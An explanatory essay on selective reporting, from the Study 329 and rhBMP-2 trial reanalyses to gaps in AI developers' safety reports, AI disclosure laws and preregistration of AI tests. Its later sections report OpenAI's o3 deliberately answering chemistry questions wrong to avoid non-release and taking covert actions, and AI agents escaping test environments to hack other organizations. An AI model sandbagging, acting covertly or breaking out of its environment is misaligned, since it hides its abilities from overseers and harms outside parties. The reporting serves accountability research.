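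Patient-level data restore some of the detail lost in summaries. They include the database, with a row for each patient or event, and sometimes the case report forms. With the database, an outsider can rerun the main analysis, handle dropouts differently, pool patients from several trials, or count deaths over a different period, as the plaintiffs' expert did with Vioxx.

Independent researchers can also regroup side effects that were recorded under different terms. Suppose 12 of 93 patients on a drug become agitated, and staff record four of them under agitation, three under anxiety, three under nervousness and two under hyperactivity. The problem affected 13 percent of patients, but each term covers less than 5 percent, so an article that lists only side effects above that level will omit it. Le Noury, Nardo and colleagues (2015) call this dilution in *Restoring Study 329*, their reanalysis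 of an article that used a 5 percent cut-off.

### From proposal to publication

The three best-known platforms for sharing trial data are YODA, ClinicalStudyDataRequest and Vivli. YODA, the Yale University Open Data Access project, began with data on Medtronic's bone protein and later added trials from Johnson & Johnson. GSK started ClinicalStudyDataRequest in 2013, and other companies joined it. Vivli, a nonprofit that opened in 2018, also takes trials from universities.

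The steps are similar on all three. A researcher picks trials from the list and submits a proposal covering the analysis plan and the team's qualifications and conflicts of interest. The company checks whether it can supply the data without identifying patients, and reviewers judge whether the proposal makes scientific sense. After the researcher's institution signs the agreement, the researcher can usually take only summary results out of the secure system and is expected to publish them.

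The platforms differ mainly in who can refuse a request for data. The Yale team decides at YODA, and an independent panel decides at ClinicalStudyDataRequest. On Vivli, some companies leave the decision to a panel and others make it themselves.

### Study 329

SmithKline Beecham, which later became part of GSK, enrolled 275 depressed adolescents in Study 329 between 1994 and 1997, at 12 centers in the United States and Canada. They took paroxetine (Paxil), the older antidepressant imipramine, or placebo for eight weeks. The protocol named two primary outcomes: the change in the Hamilton depression score, and the share of patients who "responded", meaning their score fell by at least half or to 8 or below. Under the protocol, a 4-point advantage over placebo on the Hamilton score counted as large enough to matter.

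Scores fell by 10.7 points on paroxetine and 9.1 on placebo. About 67 percent of patients responded on paroxetine and 55 percent on placebo. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 2001 article on the trial, published in a leading child psychiatry journal, nevertheless called the drug effective and well tolerated.

The reanalysis produced the same figures for these outcomes as GSK's clinical study report, but the two sides disagreed about which outcomes should count. Four other measures of depression showed a significant benefit, but none was in the protocol. GSK's report said they came from an analysis plan made about two months before the blind was broken. Le Noury and colleagues repeatedly asked GSK for evidence of that plan and never received any.

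*Study 329* (Healy, 2015) includes a letter in which nine of the original authors defended the added outcomes, along with a reply. They said the academic researchers, not the company, had added the outcomes before anyone broke the blind, because specialists had come to doubt that the Hamilton scale worked well in young people. They also pointed out that their article had reported the negative results.

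A dated plan would have refuted the charge that the authors picked outcomes because the results were favorable. Without one, their defense depends on the explanation about the Hamilton scale, which doesn't fit the changes very well. In *Study 329*, a later response, the reanalysis team of Jureidini, Healy and colleagues notes that two of the added outcomes were based on the Hamilton scale, while the planned secondary outcomes that the authors dropped were not.

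The same response counts 19 outcomes added to the original eight. If all 27 were unrelated, a useless drug would have about an even chance of at least one false positive in its favor. Depression measures overlap, so they tend to succeed or fail together, and four successes are weaker evidence than they sound. GSK does not seem to have relied on them with the FDA. According to Healy, the company described the trial as negative when it sent the agency the results in 2002, and the agency agreed.

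### Recounting the harms

The larger change was in the harms. The table compares paroxetine with placebo in the three accounts of the trial.

| Account | Patients with suicidal or self-injuring behavior (paroxetine v. placebo) | All adverse events (paroxetine v. placebo) |
|---|---|---|
| 2001 article | 5 v. 1 | 265 v. 207 |
| Company's clinical study report | 7 v. 1 | 338 v. 277 |
| 2015 reanalysis | 11 v. 2 | 481 v. 330 |

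The company coded suicidal thoughts and acts as "emotional lability". Le Noury and colleagues recoded the events from the doctors' original words and included the period when patients were tapering off the drug. With 93 patients on paroxetine and 87 on placebo, the originally reported split of 5 to 1 could easily be chance. By a standard test, a split as uneven as the 11 to 2 found in the reanalysis would arise by chance only about one time in 50. The reanalysts did not run such a test, and they acknowledge that other coders might classify a few cases differently.

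The article had also grouped psychiatric problems with headaches and dizziness under "nervous system", which gave 115 events on paroxetine and 65 on placebo. Headaches and dizziness are common whatever patients take. Without them, there were 61 events on paroxetine and 15 on placebo.

The reanalysis found more adverse events on placebo as well as on paroxetine, so the totals in the last column changed the comparison less than their size suggests. The rate of adverse events per patient on paroxetine was 1.2 times the placebo rate in the article and 1.4 times in the reanalysis.

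The high dose of imipramine, the comparison drug, may also have made paroxetine's side effects look mild. Patients on imipramine took an average of 206 mg a day, compared with about 140 mg in six earlier company trials in adults, and about a third dropped out because of side effects.

### Did the case report forms matter?

GSK approved the team's analysis plan in December 2013, five weeks after receiving it. After more negotiation, it also supplied the case report forms of all 275 patients, about 77,000 pages. The team could see them only through a remote desktop, one page at a time, and could not print them. One researcher spent about a thousand hours reading the forms of 93 patients, whom the team chose because they had dropped out or become suicidal.

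The team found 23 adverse events on the paroxetine forms that staff had not copied into the company's listings, or 14 percent of the total, and 10 on the placebo forms, or 13 percent. These shares are nearly equal, so careless copying is a better explanation than selective reporting.

Le Noury and colleagues took their count of 11 suicidal events from the clinical study report, whose appendices list the doctors' own words patient by patient. GSK had made the report public to settle a lawsuit that New York's attorney general filed in 2004. The case report forms therefore mattered less to the main finding than some accounts suggest. *Sharing Individual Participant Data within the Context of the Trial Reporting System*, for example, credits the forms with letting the team reclassify suicidal events. Listings like those in the appendices are worth having even when nobody can get the forms.

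The original authors had two fair complaints about the recount. First, the team used a coding dictionary that was not available during the trial, so the original authors could not have been expected to match it. Second, the team required statistical significance for benefits but not for harms. There is a good reason for that difference, since few trials are large enough to prove a harm, but the team could still have reported margins of error.

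### The dispute over retraction

The 2001 article stayed in the *Journal of the American Academy of Child & Adolescent Psychiatry* without a warning for ten years after the reanalysis appeared in the BMJ. By October 2025, other papers had cited the 2001 article 451 times, according to Retraction Watch's *Controversial Paxil “Study 329” earns expression of concern after critic sues publisher* (2025).

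GSK's $3 billion settlement with the US government in 2012 covered an allegation that it had helped prepare and distribute a misleading journal article. In 2013, GSK told the reanalysts that it did "not agree that the article is false, fraudulent or misleading". Critics also said that a company writer had ghostwritten the article, which the authors denied.

On September 8, 2025, George Murgatroyd, a lawyer who had represented families whose children died by suicide after taking Paxil, sued Elsevier, which publishes the journal, and the academy that owns it. He argued that selling the article broke the District of Columbia's consumer protection law, and he asked the court to order a retraction. On September 30 the journal published an expression of concern. It did not say what the concerns were, and Peter Doshi, a BMJ editor and longtime critic of the study, complained about the omission.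 The academy declined to discuss its review, so only the timing suggests a link to the lawsuit.

A judge dismissed the lawsuit over Study 329 on March 24, 2026, because Murgatroyd had not shown that a journal article is a consumer good. The judge did not rule on whether the article was accurate, and Murgatroyd may file again. Retraction Watch's *Judge tosses lawsuit over controversial Paxil ‘Study 329’* (2026) reported that the journal's review was still open.

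The case for retraction is stronger on harms than on benefits. The article printed the failed primary outcomes, so a careful reader could have discounted its conclusion. But no reader could have learned from it that the company's own 1998 report listed seven patients with suicidal or self-injuring behavior on paroxetine instead of five.

Other researchers now have to account for trials like this one. In *Comparative efficacy of antidepressants for acute adolescent major depressive disorder*, Gong, Zeng and colleagues (2026) set out to measure how much older trials with serious data problems had affected the overall estimates.

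### Two teams and one bone protein

Surgeons who fuse two bones in the spine usually need extra bone to join them, and they often take it from the patient's hip. Medtronic's Infuse Bone Graft uses a protein called rhBMP-2 to grow new bone, so surgeons don't have to take any from the hip.

Before 2009, Medtronic's trials of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 (rhBMP-2) reported good results and few or no harms, according to the Congress of Neurological Surgeons. *A critical review of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 trials* (Carragee, Hurwitz and Weiner, 2011) checked 13 articles on rhBMP-2 against FDA documents and later studies. The articles covered 780 patients treated with the protein and attributed no harms to it, but the other sources showed clear risks.

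Medtronic then gave YODA its patient-level data, and teams at the University of York in England and Oregon Health & Science University analyzed them separately. Both teams published their results in the same issue of the Annals of Internal Medicine in June 2013.

| | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Randomized trials | 11 | 13 |
| Benefit | Fusion rate 12 percent higher, but too little pain relief to matter | No proven advantage over a bone graft |
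| Cancer | About twice as common, which could be chance | About 3.5 times as common, but with few cases of varied types |

The York review, *Safety and effectiveness of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 for spinal fusion* (2013), compared the protein only with bone from the patient's hip. The Oregon team also accepted other comparisons, which may explain some of the differences between their findings. Both concluded that the protein may help bones fuse, as seen on X-rays, but does not make patients feel noticeably better.

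The journal's editor, Christine Laine, wrote that the two groups had reached essentially the same conclusions and that this should temper enthusiasm for the product, according to Medical Xpress' *Previous studies overstated evidence on Medtronic spinal fusion product, review finds* (2013). Their conclusions were similar on the product's benefits but less so on cancer. Commissioning two teams revealed uncertainty about the cancer risk, which the York review described as unproven while the Oregon review gave patients more reason to worry.

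The Oregon review, *Effectiveness and harms of recombinant human bone morphogenetic protein-2 in spine fusion* (2013), concluded that earlier disclosure of all the data would have informed doctors and the public better than the first articles did. By 2013, surgeons had been using the protein for about a decade.

### How often do reanalyses change the conclusion?

Researchers reanalyzed Study 329 and the rhBMP-2 trials because people already suspected a problem, so these cases are weak evidence about trials in general. *Reanalyses of Randomized Clinical Trial Data* (Ebrahim, Sohani and colleagues, 2014) searched for all published reanalyses of patient-level data from randomized trials and found only 37. Entirely independent authors wrote five of them, and at least one of the original researchers took part in each of the others.

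Thirteen of the 37 reanalyses (35 percent) reached a different conclusion about which patients to treat. Nine of the 13 supported treating more patients, one supported treating fewer, and three supported treating different ones. So when researchers reanalyzed their own data and reached a new conclusion, it usually favored wider use of the treatment. The 35 percent is probably too high for reanalyses in general, because a reanalysis that confirms the original result is harder to publish.

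Naudet, Sakarovitch and colleagues (2018) requested the data from 37 trials published in the BMJ and PLOS Medicine, which require authors to share their data. They received enough data to reanalyze 17 trials (46 percent) and fully reproduced the primary outcomes of 14. Two of the other three contained errors that did not change the conclusions, and the third did not describe its methods well enough for anyone to repeat them.

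Reanalysts reproduced the results of 14 of the 17 trials they could check, which suggests that the calculations were mostly sound. This is weaker evidence of honest reporting, because more than half of the trials sampled could not be checked, and researchers who know their results are shaky have more reason to withhold the data. Reproducing a result also means repeating the original analysis with the original choice of outcomes. Study 329 would have passed that test on its primary outcomes, since the reanalysis matched the company's figures. Its problems were the added outcomes and the coding of harms, which a reanalyst finds only by going back to the protocol and the patients' records.

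### Who reanalyzes, and which trials?

Reanalysts can be as biased as companies. Healy had been an expert witness for people suing over paroxetine, and a law firm had paid Jureidini to analyze GSK's documents in a class action over Study 329. The team acknowledged that doubts about the original article had brought some of its members together. To limit bias, it kept coders from knowing which drug a patient had taken, followed the company's protocol, and posted its data for others to recode. These precautions work better than a declaration of interests, though only if somebody recodes the data. The rhBMP-2 project had a stronger safeguard because it used two teams, and comparing their results would reveal if either had steered its own.

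Most researchers who request data from the platforms want to answer a new question, such as whether a drug works better in older patients, rather than check the original result. This is a good use of data that patients took risks to provide, but a platform can approve hundreds of requests without anyone looking for selective reporting. Reanalyzing a trial to check its result is slow and brings little credit. The Study 329 team worked without a grant and exchanged more than 250,000 words of email over two years.

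Companies also choose which trials to list on a platform, so a company could list its successful trials and leave out one that raised a safety concern. A researcher would notice the omission only by comparing the list with a trial registry or, for older trials, the FDA's files.

Even with complete data, a reanalysis cannot recover harms that the original trial did not record. In the rhBMP-2 trials, the Oregon team found that investigators had recorded harms poorly and that the people judging outcomes knew which treatment each patient had received. Neither team reanalyzing the trials could correct these problems. In Study 329, at least 1,000 pages were missing from the forms the team read, with no apparent pattern. The protocol also told doctors to find side effects by asking a general question, such as whether the patient felt different since the last visit. Any count based on the answers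 would miss a teenager who had suicidal thoughts but did not mention them.

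## What do AI developers leave out of their safety reports?

When an AI company releases a new model, it usually publishes a system card, a document that describes the model's tests and risks. The company runs most of the tests itself and, apart from some recent legal requirements, decides what goes into the card. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga et al., 2025) noted that no reporting standard was in wide use and that companies varied widely in how much detail they gave.

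A system card is closer to a journal article than to a drug application. Turner and colleagues could check journal articles against the FDA's files because the FDA had records of every trial. Some AI developers share details of their tests with government institutes, but outsiders have no complete file to check a system card against. They can often see that something is missing, but they can't tell whether the company never ran the test, forgot to mention it or hid the result.

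### How Cruise described a crash

The clearest case of an AI developer withholding evidence from a regulator involves a driverless car, because carmakers do have to file safety reports. A 2021 order from NHTSA, the US road safety agency, requires companies to report certain crashes of automated cars within a day of learning about them and to update the report on the tenth day.

On the night of October 2, 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise, a robotaxi company majority-owned by General Motors. The car braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet underneath it.

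The table combines three official accounts: NHTSA's *Consent Order*, the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*, and the *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) from the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services in the state.

| Date in 2023 | What Cruise gave the regulator | Did it disclose the dragging? |
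|---|---|---|
| October 3 | Video call with NHTSA | No, and the video failed at that point |
| October 3 | Phone call to the CPUC | No |
| October 3 | Full video to NHTSA | Yes, on film |
| October 3 | One-day written report to NHTSA | No |
| October 11 | Ten-day written report to NHTSA | No |
| October 19 | Full video to the CPUC, after a formal request | Yes, on film |
| November 3 | Updated written report to NHTSA | Yes |

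By the morning of October 3, more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging, including some who briefed the regulators, according to an investigation by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise hired the firm and published its findings. The firm interviewed 88 people and reviewed more than 200,000 documents, but did not find that anyone had meant to mislead regulators. Staff had planned to play the full video and let it "speak for itself", but in three meetings poor internet connections probably kept officials from seeing it properly.

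This explains the briefings better than the written reports, because a bad connection wouldn't have stopped Cruise from mentioning the dragging on NHTSA's form, which asked for a description of "post-crash details". Cruise left out the dragging again eight days later. In 2024 it accepted responsibility for a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith cautioned that Quinn Emanuel's clients included both Cruise and GM, and that its report did not cover GM's internal discussions (Smith (2024)). The law firms that investigated Merck and GM had similar conflicts of interest.

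Cruise's best defense is that NHTSA had the full video before it received the first written report. But a regulator that has to find the crucial fact for itself may miss it, as NHTSA's staff did with the state trooper's report on GM's ignition switch. The CPUC went more than two weeks without the video, and its rules treat omitting an essential fact as misleading the commission, regardless of intent.

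Cruise paid $1.5 million to NHTSA and a criminal fine of $500,000. It also paid the CPUC's maximum penalty of $112,500, or $7,500 for each of 15 days, according to Claims Journal (2024). Losing its permits probably hurt Cruise more than the fines did. California suspended them on October 24, partly because of the omission, and Cruise stopped driving nationwide. When it reviewed its older crash reports, it added missing details to four, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. This could mean its staff often left details out of reports, which would make the omission less calculated but just as serious.

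### Checking system cards against a list

NHTSA could show that Cruise's reports were incomplete because the agency's form specified what belonged in them. McCaslin and colleagues wrote a comparable list for AI, called STREAM. It has 28 criteria for reporting tests of whether a model has knowledge that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. For example, a report should state how many questions the test had, who graded the answers and how human experts performed.

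In *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) applied the list to reports on three leading models from spring 2025, OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. All three researchers had helped write STREAM. For most tests, two of them scored the report separately, and then the group settled disagreements. The companies could object to the results.

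There were 23 criteria to meet, after allowing for alternatives such as human or automated grading. Eight were fully met by at least one report for at least one test, and another eight were only ever partly met. No report met any of the remaining seven. Individual tests met far fewer criteria than the reports did together. Even counting criteria that were only partly met, no test in the Gemini report met more than 5 of the 19 that applied to it, and the highest in the Claude report was 11 of 23. In OpenAI's report, one test met 11 of 20 and another met 8 of 22. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so other developers probably did worse.

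None of the three reports specified what result would have changed the company's conclusion about the model's abilities. This is like a drug trial without a primary outcome. A company that sets no threshold beforehand can look at any score and decide it is not alarming.

Some omissions changed how dangerous a model looked. Google compared Gemini's scores only with those of earlier Gemini models. When Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts, Gemini came out ahead on three of six tests and roughly level on the others. (On one test the experts had taken a harder version, so that comparison favors the model.)

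OpenAI reported that o3 and an older model, o1, both scored 59 percent on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments that asked for one correct answer from a list. SecureBio, which developed the test, later had both models pick out every correct answer, and o3 scored 44 percent to o1's 35 percent. The easier version did not show o3's improvement, but OpenAI was not concealing it, since it had stated which version it used and SecureBio published its recommended method only afterwards.

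Security is a good reason to leave out some details, because a full set of weapons questions could help people who want to build them. But Anthropic's report described a private 33-question test of bioweapons knowledge without giving a sample question, so readers could not tell whether it covered textbook facts or practical planning. One partly redacted question would have made this clearer. STREAM also allows a company to give sensitive details to an independent body, which then vouches for them in the report. Reed and colleagues counted this as meeting the criterion, so a company could keep those details private and still score well.

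### Testing with and without safeguards

A company can report its tests accurately and still mislead readers by choosing which version of the model to test. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so tests of the finished product show whether the refusals work. Testing the model without these safeguards shows what it could do if someone got around them.

Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, a post by the research group FAR.AI, found that most developers reported safety tests of either a version of the model that rarely refused requests or the finished model, but not both. OpenAI reported both for o1. Anthropic tested versions of Claude 3 and 3.5 that rarely refused, but did not report how well the finished models' safeguards worked. Google reported only on the finished Gemini 1.5. The Chinese company DeepSeek had reported no safety tests for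 its R1 model.

To show why both kinds of test matter, the researchers gave four models chemistry questions, then rewrote the questions as requests that someone building a weapon might make.

| Model | Correct answers to chemistry questions | Dangerous requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 70–75% | 50% |
| o1 | 70–75% | Under 15% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 55% | Under 15% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45% | Under 15% |

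GPT-4o and o1 look equally risky if only the first column is considered. o1 looks as safe as Gemini if only the second is considered, although o1 has much more knowledge that could be misused if its safeguards failed. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions harmless enough for the models to answer. All four models are now out of date, and the figures are weak evidence about current ones.

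### Topics that disappeared from the reports

Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, looked at a wider range of subjects in 186 reports that developers published when they released models. They scored each report from 0 (no evaluation) to 3 (a detailed evaluation) on seven topics, including bias, privacy and environmental impact. Developers averaged 0.72, compared with 2.62 for evaluations by outsiders.

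The method exaggerates the gap. The researchers searched for outside studies on each topic, so nearly all the studies they found had results to score, while a developer's report got a zero for every topic it skipped.

Changes over time are more informative because they compare developers with their own earlier reports. Meta's reports on its OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2 models scored 3 for bias, but its Llama 4 report scored 1. Reporting on environmental impact also fell sharply across the industry after the third quarter of 2023, although Meta's Llama 4 report still scored 3 on that topic. Developers evidently knew how to report on these topics but had stopped doing so.

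Anonymous interviews with developers' staff suggest why safety reports have gaps. One said of environmental impact that "companies don't want to make themselves look bad, so they just don't report anything". Another said that companies often run evaluations of social impact only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". The interviews were too few to show how common these motives are. If the second account is typical, many of the gaps exist because nobody ran the tests. A rule against withholding results would not fill those gaps, just as the EPA's reporting rule produces little from a chemical company that never tests its products.

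### The best of 27

Readers are less likely to notice that a company has chosen among its results than that it has skipped a topic. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh et al., 2025) documents such selection on Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A few companies could test several private versions of a model there and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 private versions before it released Llama 4.

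Even if 27 versions are equally good, the highest score will on average be about two standard deviations above their true level. Chubu Electric exploited the same effect with its earthquake simulations. Trying out 27 versions is ordinary product development, but the published score is misleading if the company chose the version by that score and neither retested it nor disclosed how many it tried.

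Chatbot Arena measures popularity, not safety. On a weapons test, a company would have a motive to publish the lowest score instead of the highest. McCaslin and colleagues cite the study as a warning of what could happen with safety tests, not as evidence that it has happened.

### What Anthropic redacted

A company's reasons for withholding evidence are easier to judge if an outsider has seen it. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests advanced AI models, had such access at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. It wanted to measure how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which matters for safety because faster development leaves less time to find and fix dangers.

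According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR's staff held about 15 interviews, reviewed internal data and took no payment. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it was removing "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". It had the right to redact anything that was not public, and METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had done so.

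The reason given for these redactions is plausible. A method that speeds up one company's research would also help its rivals, and a faster race could be dangerous for everyone. But the same reason would apply to almost anything of commercial value, so readers cannot tell whether a particular redaction was made for safety or to protect commercial value.

It would help if readers could check the evidence, because the result depends on how the analysts handle the data. METR's main estimate from benchmark scores was 1.9 times the earlier rate, but other ways of handling the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Even so, the report led many people to expect advanced AI sooner, according to the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*).

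METR could also compare Anthropic's private and public statements. In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI was making its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that Anthropic was less certain in the private version. There, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered that figure more likely too high than too low, but also called a speedup above 2 plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

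The public statement was true as a best estimate, but it left out the uncertainty. Omitting a margin of error is a mild form of selective reporting, though it matters more when the estimate is this close to the threshold. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

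METR's other reviews of Anthropic have been mixed. In March, METR (2026) found the evidence in Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 "generally clearly represented". In May, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because METR thought a survey about the use of Anthropic's models was too limited to reveal much about the overall risk. For the May review, METR had read five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version.

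This arrangement is much better than the one Roche offered the Tamiflu reviewers, which would have kept even the confidentiality agreement secret. METR can tell readers that evidence is missing and whether its conclusions depend on that evidence. But Anthropic decides what to redact, whereas the European Medicines Agency makes the final decision on redactions to drug companies' reports. METR also needs Anthropic's cooperation to do another review, which gives it a reason to be tactful.

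### Unfavorable results that developers publish

Developers also publish results that reflect badly on them. In *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025), a report on work with the research group Apollo Research, OpenAI disclosed that its model o3 had sometimes underperformed on purpose. In one test, o3 learned that a model might not be released if it did too well on chemistry questions, and deliberately got some wrong. In a range of tests designed to bring out covert actions, such as withholding or distorting information, o3 took them 13 percent of the time. After OpenAI trained it not to, the figure fell to 0.4 percent. OpenAI cautioned that this kind of training could instead teach a model to hide its behavior more carefully.

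The report was unflattering to o3, although it also announced a remedy, so it is fairly good evidence that developers don't publish only flattering results. But it is poor evidence of how much they hold back, because nobody outside OpenAI has a list of its internal tests, and readers can't tell whether OpenAI had two bad results or fifty.

The finding also raises the possibility that a system card could omit a danger nobody at the company knows about, because the model deliberately failed a test of dangerous knowledge. The nearest precedent for a gap in the evidence that no manager chose is British Nuclear Fuels, where workers copied old measurements instead of checking the fuel pellets. Deliberately wrong answers can be harder to detect than copied figures, which are fairly easy to spot, because they can look the same as ignorance.

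## Would registries and data access work for AI safety tests?

The European Union's AI Act and the new American state laws require developers to publish some safety test results and send others to officials, but they don't require developers to register the tests before running them. Regulators have begun their first investigations.

### What the laws require

The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce the risks those models pose. Companies can sign a code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, a company must send the European Commission's AI Office a model report, much like a drug company's submission, by the time it releases a model in the EU. The report describes how the company assessed the model's risks and what it did about them. Unlike a new drug, which needs FDA approval, the model can be released without the AI Office's approval.

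California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), large developers must publish the results of their catastrophic risk assessments and say whether outsiders took part. They can do this in a system card. "Catastrophic" means a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in damage. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws.

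| Law | Starts | What the public gets | What only officials get | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | A summary in some cases | Model report | 3 percent of yearly sales |
| California | January 2026 | Test results | Summaries of risks from the company's own use of its models | $1 million |
| New York | January 2027 | Summary of test results | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million per violation |
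| Illinois | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | Summary of test results, and a redacted audit report | Same as California | Same as New York |

The American laws leave much of the choice of tests to the company. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires summaries of the assessments that a developer conducts under its own safety framework. The company writes the framework, so it decides which tests it has to report. If a researcher runs a test outside the framework and gets an alarming result, the company may be free to leave that result out.

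New York's rule on redactions is better. A developer may remove trade secrets or dangerous details, but it must describe what kind of material it removed and why, and keep the full version for five years so that investigators could ask for it.

California and New York also ban materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except those that were reasonable and made in good faith. California's lawmakers added their exception late, according to a California Legislature analysis. The exception protects honest mistakes, but Merck could also have used such an exception to argue that it sincerely attributed the deaths on Vioxx to chance and that on-treatment analysis was a reasonable method.

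One objection in a LessWrong discussion, *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, is that companies may find it safest to say nothing about catastrophic risk. This is a real danger for interviews and blog posts, but a smaller one for system cards, because large developers have to publish their assessments.

### The first investigations

In the summer of 2026, AI agents at OpenAI and Anthropic got out of their test environments and hacked other organizations. OpenAI's models breached Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organizations. Both companies disclosed the incidents themselves.

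OpenAI and Anthropic also voluntarily gave documents to the AI Office, but the office judged the documents insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). Bloomberg reported that the Commission plans to open formal investigations in December or January, according to Stanciuc's *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (2026). On the record, the Commission said only that it was assessing the companies' replies.

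The investigations may fail because the AI Act exempts research, and lawyers doubt that it covers incidents during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the hacks could still count as a failure to assess risks. If the lawyers are right, the law covers a model once it is on the market but not while the company runs most of its safety tests, which matters for every remedy discussed here.

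New York's duty to report incidents within 72 hours might not have covered the hacks either. Most of its definitions of a "critical safety incident" require death, injury or catastrophic harm. The exception covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk.

California has gone furthest: its attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI in late September and sued in November, alleging that the company had "misled and endangered the public" by testing advanced models without adequate safeguards (California Attorney General's Office, *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations. Like the lawsuits against Merck and DuPont, this one could bring out internal documents that no disclosure law requires the company to release.

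### What counts as one test?

A registry works only if people can agree on what to count. Drug trials are easy to count because each one needs ethical approval, patients and usually several years. AI tests have no such natural unit. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (Vaccaro, 2026) says that running one more version of an experiment takes seconds and costs pennies.

Suppose a company tests a model's knowledge of biological weapons on a scale of 0 to 100, and a score of 45 or more triggers extra safeguards. The model's true score is 50, but the result varies from run to run with a standard deviation of 4 points. The company runs the test ten times.

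The lowest of ten random draws from a bell curve is, on average, 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. Here that is 50 − 1.54 × 4, or about 44, which is under the threshold.

| What the company reports | Average reported score | Chance that it falls below 45 |
|---|---|---|
| A single run | 50 | 11 percent |
| The average of ten runs | 50 | About 1 in 25,000 |
| The lowest of ten runs | 44 | 67 percent |

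Every score in the table is genuine, and the company could produce this result without intending to. Staff might rerun a test after a high score because they suspected a bug, but accept a low score without checking it.

If the company discloses the number of runs, readers can easily correct the score. A reader who knows that 44 was the lowest of ten scores, with a spread of 4 points, can add the 6 points back. Always reporting the highest score would be a poor alternative, because a model with a true score of 40 would then reach the threshold two times out of three.

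Averaging removes the luck but not the effect of the company's other choices, such as how to word the questions, which tools to give the model and how long to let it work. Vaccaro simulated anchoring, the tendency of a first number to pull later estimates toward it, across 2,430 combinations of model, wording and other settings. The results ranged from strong anchoring to strong reverse anchoring. A researcher could have picked three models that agreed and presented them as confirmation. This experiment on AI behavior was not a company's safety test, but safety testers make many of the same choices.

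Developers could register one entry for each danger, such as help with biological weapons, in each model release. This would be more practical than registering every run, which would produce too many entries to read. Each entry would name the main test and the threshold in advance, and could later give the number of runs and the range of scores. AI developers have an advantage over drug companies here, because the computers that run the tests can log each run automatically. A company could still delete a log, but that would be harder to explain as an oversight.

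### Writing the plan down first

Vaccaro proposes a template for preregistration, which means committing publicly to a plan before collecting data. Researchers would name the exact model version, include the full prompts, choose a primary outcome and say how they will treat refusals. They would also disclose how many prompts and models they had already tried. This last disclosure is unusual and useful, because researchers could otherwise try fifteen prompts in a pilot and register only the best one.

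Some evidence from psychology suggests that preregistration works. Vaccaro cites research showing that preregistered studies report smaller effects and more null results than other studies. This comparison has the same weakness as the one for heart trials, because careful researchers may be more likely to preregister.

AI companies already publish something like a protocol. The American state laws require large developers to publish a framework describing the thresholds they use to decide whether a model is dangerous. But a company can change its framework and has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons. It could therefore find that a model crosses a threshold, move the threshold, release the model and explain afterwards. Requiring the explanation before the release would close this gap with little extra work.

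Registering a plan is harder for AI tests than for drug trials, partly because developers keep training a model while they test it. The version in the plan may not be the version that customers get, whereas a pill stays the same from the trial to the pharmacy. The plan needs a way to record changes, as trial registries have. The COMPare team accepted changed outcomes if the authors declared them, and the same rule would suit a changed model.

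Publication can also spoil a test. Developers train models on text from the internet, so a later model may have seen the questions and answers. Some questions, such as those about weapons, are too dangerous to publish. A company could avoid both problems by depositing its plan with a regulator and publishing only a digital fingerprint, a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the plan. Outsiders would know that the plan existed when the fingerprint was published, but they would have to trust the regulator to compare the plan with the results.

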